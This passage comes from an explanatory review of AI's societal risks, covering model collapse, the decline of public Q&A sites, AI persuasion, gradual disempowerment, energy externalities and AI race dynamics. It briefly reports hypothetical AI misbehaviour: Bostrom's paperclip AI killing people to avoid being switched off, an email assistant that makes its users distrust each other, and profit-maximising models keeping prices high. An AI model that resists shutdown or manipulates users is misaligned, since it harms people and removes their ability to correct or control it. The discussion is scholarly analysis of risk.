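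Old web pages stay online when a company trains a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding new model output to it. The language models got worse when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved when it was added to. In the example above, keeping the original texts and adding nine more sets of 100 would leave at least three mentions of the disease among 1,000 texts, so it could become rarer but couldn't disappear.

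They also proved a result for a simple kind of statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, it grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total, so its errors matter less.

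These experiments also used small models, and the original data were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models that generated pictures of faces did lose some variety even when the data accumulated. They still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is, partly because they define collapse differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes another work's proof that even 0.1 percent of model-written data can stop a model from improving further. This is consistent with the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether errors grow without limit, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise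 argues that accumulating data prevents collapse but can't make successive models better.

Researchers agree more on the extreme case. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if developers train only on model output, and that keeping enough real data in the mix is critical to avoiding it. Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely in practice, but they expect models to lose some rare cases and say nobody knows how many. Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 reply, so the two papers are not independent.

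Bengio and colleagues report that models kept improving through 2025, while AI text on the web was increasing rapidly, which is evidence against a general collapse. But many of the gains came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A model can also get better at mathematics while losing information about minority dialects or rare diseases, and average scores would not show that loss.

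### Fewer public questions and answers

Old data doesn't contain answers to questions about software created later. Programmers used to ask these questions on public sites like Stack Overflow, where one good answer could go on to help thousands of other people. A chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked.

Stack Overflow was already losing activity before ChatGPT's release, so comparing its activity before and after the release would prove little about ChatGPT's effect. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less useful. If all the sites would otherwise have followed similar trends, any extra decline at Stack Overflow is a sign of ChatGPT's effect.

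Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent relative to the sites used for comparison. If those sites also lost some posts to ChatGPT, the true effect was larger. The decline was similar among experienced and inexperienced users, and the ratings of the remaining posts did not change significantly. This suggests the site lost good questions and answers as well as beginners' duplicates.

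Another 2024 study, by Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen, found falling activity on Stack Overflow but no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit. This may be because Reddit users value the company of other programmers, which is harder for a chatbot to replace.

Evidence is mixed on whether ChatGPT has reduced the use of Wikipedia. Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl compared 12 language editions and found no fall in readers or editing after ChatGPT's release, but readership grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. In 2025, Liang Lyu and colleagues compared articles within Wikipedia and found that, among new and popular articles, views and edits fell more for those that resembled what ChatGPT could write. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia should affect both kinds of article, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.

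In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the site's human page views had fallen by about 8 percent in a year. It blamed AI answers in search engines and young people's preference for social video, but the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers and donors, and in time fewer corrections. Later models would have less new human writing to learn from. AI companies could learn from their users' conversations instead, but those are private, so outsiders couldn't check the answers in them or use them to train competing models.

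People don't necessarily learn less from chatbots than from web searches, at least while the public sources behind the answers are good. In 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, in which researching political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge as much as searching the web did. Such trials can't show what would happen if the websites declined.

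### Persuasion, elections and trust

People often combine three different claims about AI and public debate: that it can persuade individuals, that it can change election results, and that it makes people distrust all evidence. The evidence is strongest for persuasion and weakest for election results.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. In the largest test of persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common fear, mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a political campaign would have a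 reason to accept more false claims.

Chatbots can also shift voters' opinions of candidates. In a 2025 study by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at around 10 points. But the researchers had recruited people to talk to a chatbot, and a real campaign would first have to get voters to use one.

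The main obstacle to changing an election with a chatbot is getting enough voters to talk to it. Suppose a million people vote and a campaign persuades 2 percent of them to talk to its chatbot. If 3 percent of those 20,000 people switch to the campaign's side, it gains 600 votes and its opponent loses 600, which changes the margin by 0.12 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but researchers could hardly detect it in the result.

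Zhongren Chen and colleagues accounted for this problem of reach in a 2025 study with 10,417 participants. They found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, and estimated that winning over a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. But they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence the same year and argued that fears about AI's effect on the 2024 elections were overblown, partly because mass persuasion is difficult with any technology. None of these studies shows that AI changed who won an election.

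The remaining claim is that fakes also make people doubt real evidence. In 2025, Filipe Campante and colleagues reported an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI images. These readers' trust in news fell slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations, and they also trusted the newspaper less. Yet they visited its website 2.5 percent more in the following days, and about a third fewer cancelled their subscriptions over the next five months.

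Dishonest politicians could also benefit if people doubt real evidence. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, in which politicians dismissed true reports of a scandal as misinformation. This won back some support when the report was in writing, but not when there was a video. People may be more willing to doubt videos now that AI makes far more convincing ones.

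There is some evidence that awareness of fakes lowers trust, but not that it makes people stop believing everything. The German readers tended to turn to a source they considered reliable rather than give up on news altogether. But they already read a well-known newspaper, and people with no source they trust may react differently.

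## Can gradual changes add up to a catastrophe?

A society could probably cope with fewer entry-level jobs, weaker skills or less trust in the news if it faced only one of these problems. But some researchers think many such problems together could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's ability to thrive.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is one overwhelming event. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because people might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that leave society less and less able to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent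 collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

### How a blackout could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative catastrophe with an invented scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes make it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with problems at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

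The scenario draws on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect each other. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads along connections and grows through feedback. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Past some threshold, a small disturbance can abruptly change the whole system. Kasirzadeh applies this analysis to the economy, politics and the military, where trouble in one can worsen trouble in the others.

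Whether small harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair them. Suppose AI adds 2 units of damage to society every year, and people repair 10 percent of the existing damage each year. Damage levels off at 20 units, because people then repair as much as AI adds. If they repair only 5 percent a year, damage rises towards 40 units. If society becomes liable to collapse at 30 units, damage never reaches that threshold at the 10 percent repair rate but passes it in the 28th year at 5 percent. These numbers are invented. Kasirzadeh gives no real ones and leaves the question of where the threshold lies to later research.

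Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic, and international connections also helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines. Her scenario also needs a deliberate attack as its final shock, so it combines misuse with systemic risk.

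### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no attack and no sudden shock. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the institutions they live under, even if no AI system tries to seize power. The argument has six premises:

1. The economy, culture and governments broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
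2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and governments affect each other, so a loss of influence in one can speed up losses in the others.
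6. If these losses continue together, people will end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and the change will be effectively irreversible.

Governments show how the second and third premises work. A dictator who ignores public opinion still needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines do that work, nobody is left to refuse. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies also has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

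Kulveit and colleagues see a comparable safeguard in culture. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

Using one system to protect people from another can backfire. If AI takes most jobs, a government could pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes.

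Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people live comfortably but have little say in where society is going. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### Which premises have evidence?

| Premise | Evidence | What is missing |
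|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens | Proof that being needed is what makes institutions treat people well |
| 3. AI reduces that need | Fewer young workers in some exposed occupations | Any general loss of jobs so far |
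| 4. AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | Language models told to maximise profit kept prices high in experiments | Evidence from most real markets and from governments |
| 5. Losses reinforce each other | Tobacco companies used their money to influence both laws and public attitudes | Evidence that such links usually do more harm than good |
| 6. People permanently lose influence | None directly | A case to observe |

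Much of the argument depends on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the history of democracy, in which governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended political rights. They also point to oil states, whose rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing the public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "intelligence curse", the hypothesis that automation could harm advanced economies as oil is thought to have harmed some exporters.

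But being useful has not always protected people. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and gave them almost no rights. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power in many democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, although its government still taxes its citizens heavily. These cases suggest that laws and political organisation matter as well as economic usefulness. They don't show that rights would survive if almost nobody's work were needed, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

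Another criticism, made in *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is that institutions today may not serve people well enough for the first premise to hold. If they don't, people may have less influence to lose, but they also have weaker means of correcting mistakes. Remedies would then have to do more than preserve what exists.

### When nobody in particular is responsible

If each company and voter makes a sensible choice, it may be unclear whom to blame for the result. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for the technology and what they intended.

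| Type | When it applies | Example from Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is mainly accountable for the technology | The flash crash of 2010 |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a major effect on society | A chatbot's advice spreads among friends, and many quit their jobs |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a large effect, but not a harmful one | An email assistant learns to make its users distrust each other |
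| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators expect harm but are pursuing something else | A company keeps a profitable system that causes problems for its users |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Creators outside government intend harm | Terrorism |
| 6. State weaponisation | A government intends harm | War |

Only the last two types involve an intention to harm. The creators don't foresee the harm in types 2 and 3, but in type 4 they do, as did the reinsurance company that cut its inspectors in Perrow's story. Type 1 is closest to structural risk, and Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for it.

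In their main story about type 1, an economy stops serving people. Companies adopt software that helps managers, and eventually the software does the managers' jobs. Automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they can negotiate faster, and companies that insist on human staff go out of business. In time, automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need.

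At first, most people benefit. Goods get cheaper, and many workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. But the companies no longer need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect farmland or drinking water. By the time people agree that this is dangerous, they depend on the companies for basic goods and can't easily shut them down.

Critch and Russell present this story as fiction rather than a forecast. It shows how competition could produce the result, but it assumes that governments fail to regulate the companies while people still can. A company that drains a river is also still responsible for doing so, even if many others share responsibility for the overall outcome.

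AI agents could make responsibility harder to trace. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails. In one, agents create further agents and models train other models, so the chain of responsibility keeps changing. Critch and Russell conclude that auditing companies one at a time isn't enough, and that some institution needs to monitor how their systems interact worldwide and check that people can still shut those systems down.

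### Would AI hold the power, or a few people?

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people in general will lose influence, but a critic says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it is more likely that a small number of owners, executives and officials will gain it.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and owners of shares, land and other capital get 40. AI then takes over all the work, and output triples. If AI systems own nothing, the owners get all 300. People as a whole are richer, but those who lived on wages earn nothing. A 20 percent tax would raise 60, enough to replace every lost wage. But ordinary people would then depend on a government to collect the money and pass it on, when neither the government nor the owners need their work.

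The critic accepts that this could concentrate power to an extreme degree without anyone planning a coup. Rich companies could lobby for favourable rules that make them richer still. But he doubts that the people at the top would lose control too if their AI systems were aligned, meaning the systems did what these people wanted. A few dozen leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to stop. His rough guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

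A co-author of the paper replied in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real control. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, an AI system could serve the interests of a government department while the minister in charge just approves its decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the advantages.

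These examples show that ownership and titles don't guarantee power. But the landowners lost their power to other people, not to machines, which fits the critic's view at least as well. Another commenter objected that kings did not drift into irrelevance. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and later kings gave up power partly because they feared the same fate.

Cheaper persuasion could also help those who already have power. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model of leaders who need majority support but don't know which policies they will want later. A divided public suits them, because persuading a few people can then change which side has the majority. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the leaders in the model divide the public faster. Competition between two groups of leaders can reverse this, since each may prefer a united public that its rival can't easily win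 over.

For someone who has lost their income and influence, it may make little difference whether a machine or a billionaire has gained them, but the possible remedies differ. Governments could in principle tax a few powerful people or break up their companies, but if nobody effectively controls the AI systems, there may be no one whose agreement would be enough to change course.

### Would people notice and resist?

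Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out the ways societies push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

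Jedlička also objects that both accounts assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. If one of them automated its government first and its citizens lost influence, people elsewhere could see what happened before doing the same.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. People may notice the problem but fail to stop it, because the companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. A country that limits AI may also fall behind richer or militarily stronger rivals. If AI runs the police, protests may become much less effective.

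The history of resistance doesn't settle the dispute. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects and that the textile industry mechanised anyway. He thinks resistance to AI could lead to serious conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost out because of it, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and he doesn't claim that resistance would make the transition safe.

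A simpler objection is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out. Formally removing that power would take a change in the law, which voters could oppose. It is less clear whether elected representatives could still use their power if they relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that definition, a parliament that relies on AI for these tasks has not lost control if it could switch to other advisers or dismiss the system.

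*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that a slow problem leaves time to respond, with better information and help from AI. This works only if people can still respond by the time they are sure about the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will be able to.

### How fast, and how would anyone know?

Kulveit and colleagues say the tipping points at which people would lose influence are an open research question. They cite Critch's personal estimate of a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. Critch thinks the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, but gives no model that others could use to check these estimates.

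The argument is hard to refute because it doesn't specify a threshold or a rate. Stable wages wouldn't refute it, because Kulveit and colleagues show a possible path on which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation. If governments remain responsive to voters, a supporter can say that the decline hasn't started yet. A country where AI did most of the work and the government still served its citizens well would be strong evidence against the argument, but no such country exists today.

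Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the share of national income that goes to AI systems, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much ordinary democratic processes still influence outcomes. To test their argument with these measures, researchers would have to say in advance which changes they expect and by when. For example, they could predict that governments that get more of their revenue from AI companies will become less responsive to voters, then compare countries over time.

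Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, extends the argument with a chain of causes, as *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes it. People are less efficient than AI, so they delegate more to it, their own abilities waste away, and resistance becomes less and less possible. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, calculate a threshold for such a loss of ability, although their model doesn't cover political influence. They measure people's skill, H, on a scale from 0 to 1. D is the share of work that people hand over to AI. Skill changes at the rate

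α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The first part is what people learn from the work they still do, and the second is what they forget through lack of practice. People hand over more work as AI becomes better than they are and as others do the same.

In the simulations, people's skill falls sharply when AI reaches about 85 percent of human ability. Average skill stays above 0.8 when AI is below 80 percent, but drops to 0.59 at 85 percent and 0.16 at 90 percent. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubles the skill they keep.

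The model's precision is misleading. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues set the speed of forgetting from a single result, such as the drop in adenoma detection among Polish doctors, so matching that result doesn't test the model. Their larger test uses school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries, rather than AI use. On their measure, which relies on exams and coding tests, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in March 2023.

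The model also assumes much of the irreversibility it predicts. With no work handed over, someone at H = 0.5 learns at a rate of 0.255α, while someone at H = 0 learns at 0.01α, about 25 times more slowly. But children start with no skill and learn from teachers, so recovery would be that slow only if the teachers and textbooks had gone too.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, where a user might come to believe something false, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and seemed to send them unchanged.

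Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models to win approval might make the problem worse. This gives some support to the fourth premise.

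Two of the researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study covers single conversations, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments. Someone could follow a chatbot's advice on every message they send and still vote as they choose. People who never use a chatbot could also lose influence if their government no longer needs their votes.

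## Why would competition and liability not correct these risks on their own?

Companies already have reasons to avoid harm. If a phone maker's batteries catch fire, customers switch to another brand and injured people can sue. These pressures are weaker when a developer pays the full cost of being careful but most of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $20 million and would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $10 billion. On average, the test prevents $100 million of damage (1 percent of $10 billion), so it is well worth doing. But if the accident would cost the developer only $500 million in lost business, the test saves the developer an average of $5 million, so the developer skips it.

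The $10 billion is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't included in the price. Economists call it a market failure when externalities or similar problems lead companies to make choices that leave people as a whole worse off. Externalities can also be positive. If an AI model helps scientists find a new drug, many of the people who benefit will never have paid the developer. The argument therefore supports making companies pay for the harm they cause, but it doesn't show that there is too much AI overall.

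### Who pays for AI's electricity?

AI's electricity use is easier to measure than its effects on jobs or public debate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh, or 3 percent of the world's electricity, in 2030. A newer IEA projection, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), is roughly 1,000 TWh. These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films or store files, but AI is driving much of the growth. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, electricity use rose that year by 50 percent at AI-focused data centres, 17 percent at all data centres and 3 percent across all uses.

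The burden is heavier in some countries. In the US, data centres already use about 4.5 percent of electricity, and a government laboratory expects them to use 9.5 to 15 percent by 2030, as Marshall (2026) reports in *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*.

Pollution from generating this electricity is a standard externality. A hypothetical data centre buys a million megawatt-hours a year from gas plants at $60 per megawatt-hour, and the emissions from each megawatt-hour do $40 of damage to the climate. For $40 million a year, the company could install equipment that halves its consumption. It doesn't, because it would save only $30 million on its bill, even though the total saving would be $50 million including the avoided damage. A tax of $40 per megawatt-hour would raise the company's own saving to $50 million, so it would buy the equipment.

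If data centres push up the price of power, their neighbours pay more and the owners of power plants earn more. This may be unfair, but it mostly moves money from one group to another. A market failure is more likely when a utility builds power lines for a data centre and divides the bill among all its customers, because the data centre then has no reason to consider the full cost of its choices.

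Some American customers seem to be in this position. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future. Its independent market monitor attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from a recent auction, and $29.4 billion over four auctions, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Some of that money pays for capacity to serve data centres that may never open. These charges made up 9 percent of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). Lapp (2026), Maryland's consumer advocate, says the state's customers are bearing $2 billion of the cost of grid projects built mainly for data centres, although few of the data centres are in Maryland.

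Older data suggest the opposite. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that between 2015 and 2024, doubling a state's data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5 percent. A grid has large fixed costs, and a new customer helps to pay them. If the fixed costs are $1 billion a year, they add $100 to the price of each megawatt-hour when the grid sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, and $80 when it sells 12.5 million.

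Companies may build data centres where power is cheap, which could make the data centres appear to lower prices. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of the highways that the government planned in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables often follow those highways and attract data centres, but the old plan should have little direct effect on today's electricity prices. The researchers work for an institute that serves the power industry. They warn that the result may not hold for the much larger data centres that companies are building now.

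Both findings could be right, because new demand can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity and raise them on one that is already short of power. US household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, but this national average can't show how much new demand contributed. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) also points to storm damage, ageing equipment and fuel costs.

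In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged to protect consumers from price rises caused by data centres. PJM's market monitor says they can't keep this promise under the grid's current rules. He wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction. Even a company willing to pay its share may therefore need a regulator to create a way to do so.

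### Why efficiency may not save energy

AI companies pay for electricity, so they have a strong incentive to use less of it for each task. The IEA says that the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total consumption has still grown, partly because of the rebound effect, in which people use something more as it gets cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's demand for coal.

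*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: an improvement in efficiency, and demand that responds to price. How far total energy use rises or falls depends on the strength of that response. If the price of a task falls in line with the energy it needs, then

new energy use = old energy use × g^(ε − 1)

where g is the improvement in efficiency and ε measures how strongly demand responds to price. After a tenfold improvement, energy use falls by 68 percent if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and doubles if ε is 1.3.

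Prices have fallen. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (pieces of words) in 2020, and by early 2026 some models of similar or better quality cost $0.10. How much lower prices increase use is less clear. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform OpenRouter, found that demand overall responds only weakly to price, although some very cheap models attracted so much extra use that total consumption rose. Comparing cheap and expensive models may miss new uses that appear when all models become cheaper.

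If every task had become ten times as efficient, AI-focused data centres would have needed to do 15 times as much work to use 50 percent more electricity. Major providers reported only three times as many active users. Much of the growth must therefore come from heavier use per person, more demanding tasks or the training of new models. The IEA says that making videos or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Some of this growth is not a rebound, because people also use AI more when it gets better.

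### Environmental harm outside the data centre

Rebounds can also happen elsewhere in the economy. In their December 2025 expert assessment, Schön and colleagues distinguish indirect rebounds from economy-wide ones. In an indirect rebound, people spend the money or time that AI saves them on something that uses more resources. For example, someone who saves on fuel thanks to better route planning might spend the money on a flight. In an economy-wide rebound, AI makes the whole economy grow.

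AI can also make polluting industries more productive. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that cheaper extraction can raise demand for oil and gas and slow the move away from them. A meter at the data centre would not record the resulting emissions.

Schön and colleagues trace such harm to four conditions that reinforce each other. A few powerful companies influence the rules, weak rules let companies pass environmental costs on to others, competition rewards those that do, and secrecy makes the costs hard to see. Secrecy also keeps customers dependent on the same few companies. One recycling expert told them that some customers buy AI sorting equipment if it pays for itself within about two years, a test that gives little weight to benefits the buyer doesn't receive.

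This account explains how indirect harm could arise but not how large it is. Schön and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and they interviewed only six people, to illustrate their framework rather than test it. The IEA, however, expects economic growth from AI to raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent, while wider use of proven AI applications could save about 3 percent. The net effect could be an increase or a decrease, and the IEA expects energy policy and energy technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

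### The race to release first

Competition could also make companies less careful with the AI models themselves. Suppose two companies can each test a new model thoroughly or rush it to market. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to the companies.

| | Company B tests | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | 3 for A, 3 for B | 1 for A, 4 for B |
| Company A rushes | 4 for A, 1 for B | 2 for A, 2 for B |

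If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A is better off rushing either way, and so is B. They end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty of more than 1 for rushing would solve the problem. With a penalty of 1.5, rushing is worth 2.5 if the other company tests and 0.5 if the other company also rushes, so testing is better in both cases. The penalty could come from a court, a regulator or angry customers, or from the danger the product poses to the company itself.

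*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this last danger is often underestimated in the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to the paper, racing makes a catastrophe more likely for the racer too, winning may bring less than people expect, and one side's decision to race encourages the other to race. If so, racing is a mistake even for someone who cares only about their own interests.

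*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the gloomier conclusion that even the risk of a huge catastrophe would not deter either side from going first. For example, suppose going first is worth 10, going second is worth 2, and whoever goes first creates a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses L. Going first is then worth 10 − 0.05L and going second 2 − 0.05L, so going first is better by 8 however large L is.

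This depends on the other side going ahead anyway and being just as dangerous. If one company's restraint would persuade the other to slow down, or if the other is more careful, the size of the catastrophe matters again. A company that says it has to race because somebody worse would win is assuming that its rival is more dangerous, but the rival may believe the same about it.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

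*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the best-known formal models of such a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes and extends it. In the original model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner avoids disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0.

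If two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ, the other can overtake only by choosing a level of safety at least Δ below the leader's. Its chance of a safe win would then be about s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It will therefore overtake if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

Competition limits the leader to a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 percent.

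The table shows the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Four teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 80% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here because the leader usually has a closer rival. More surprisingly, knowing where teams stand in the race also makes it more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about their positions have to balance the chance of winning against the risk of disaster. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut safety almost completely to stay ahead.

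Sharing the winnings can help by making losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines one way to do this, in which companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), that gives a different answer about information. Two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can be sure that the other isn't secretly speeding up. A high risk of disaster also rules out endless racing in this model, whereas the size of the disaster makes no difference in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. So none of these models alone justifies concluding that companies should hide their progress, or that greater danger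 will make them stop.

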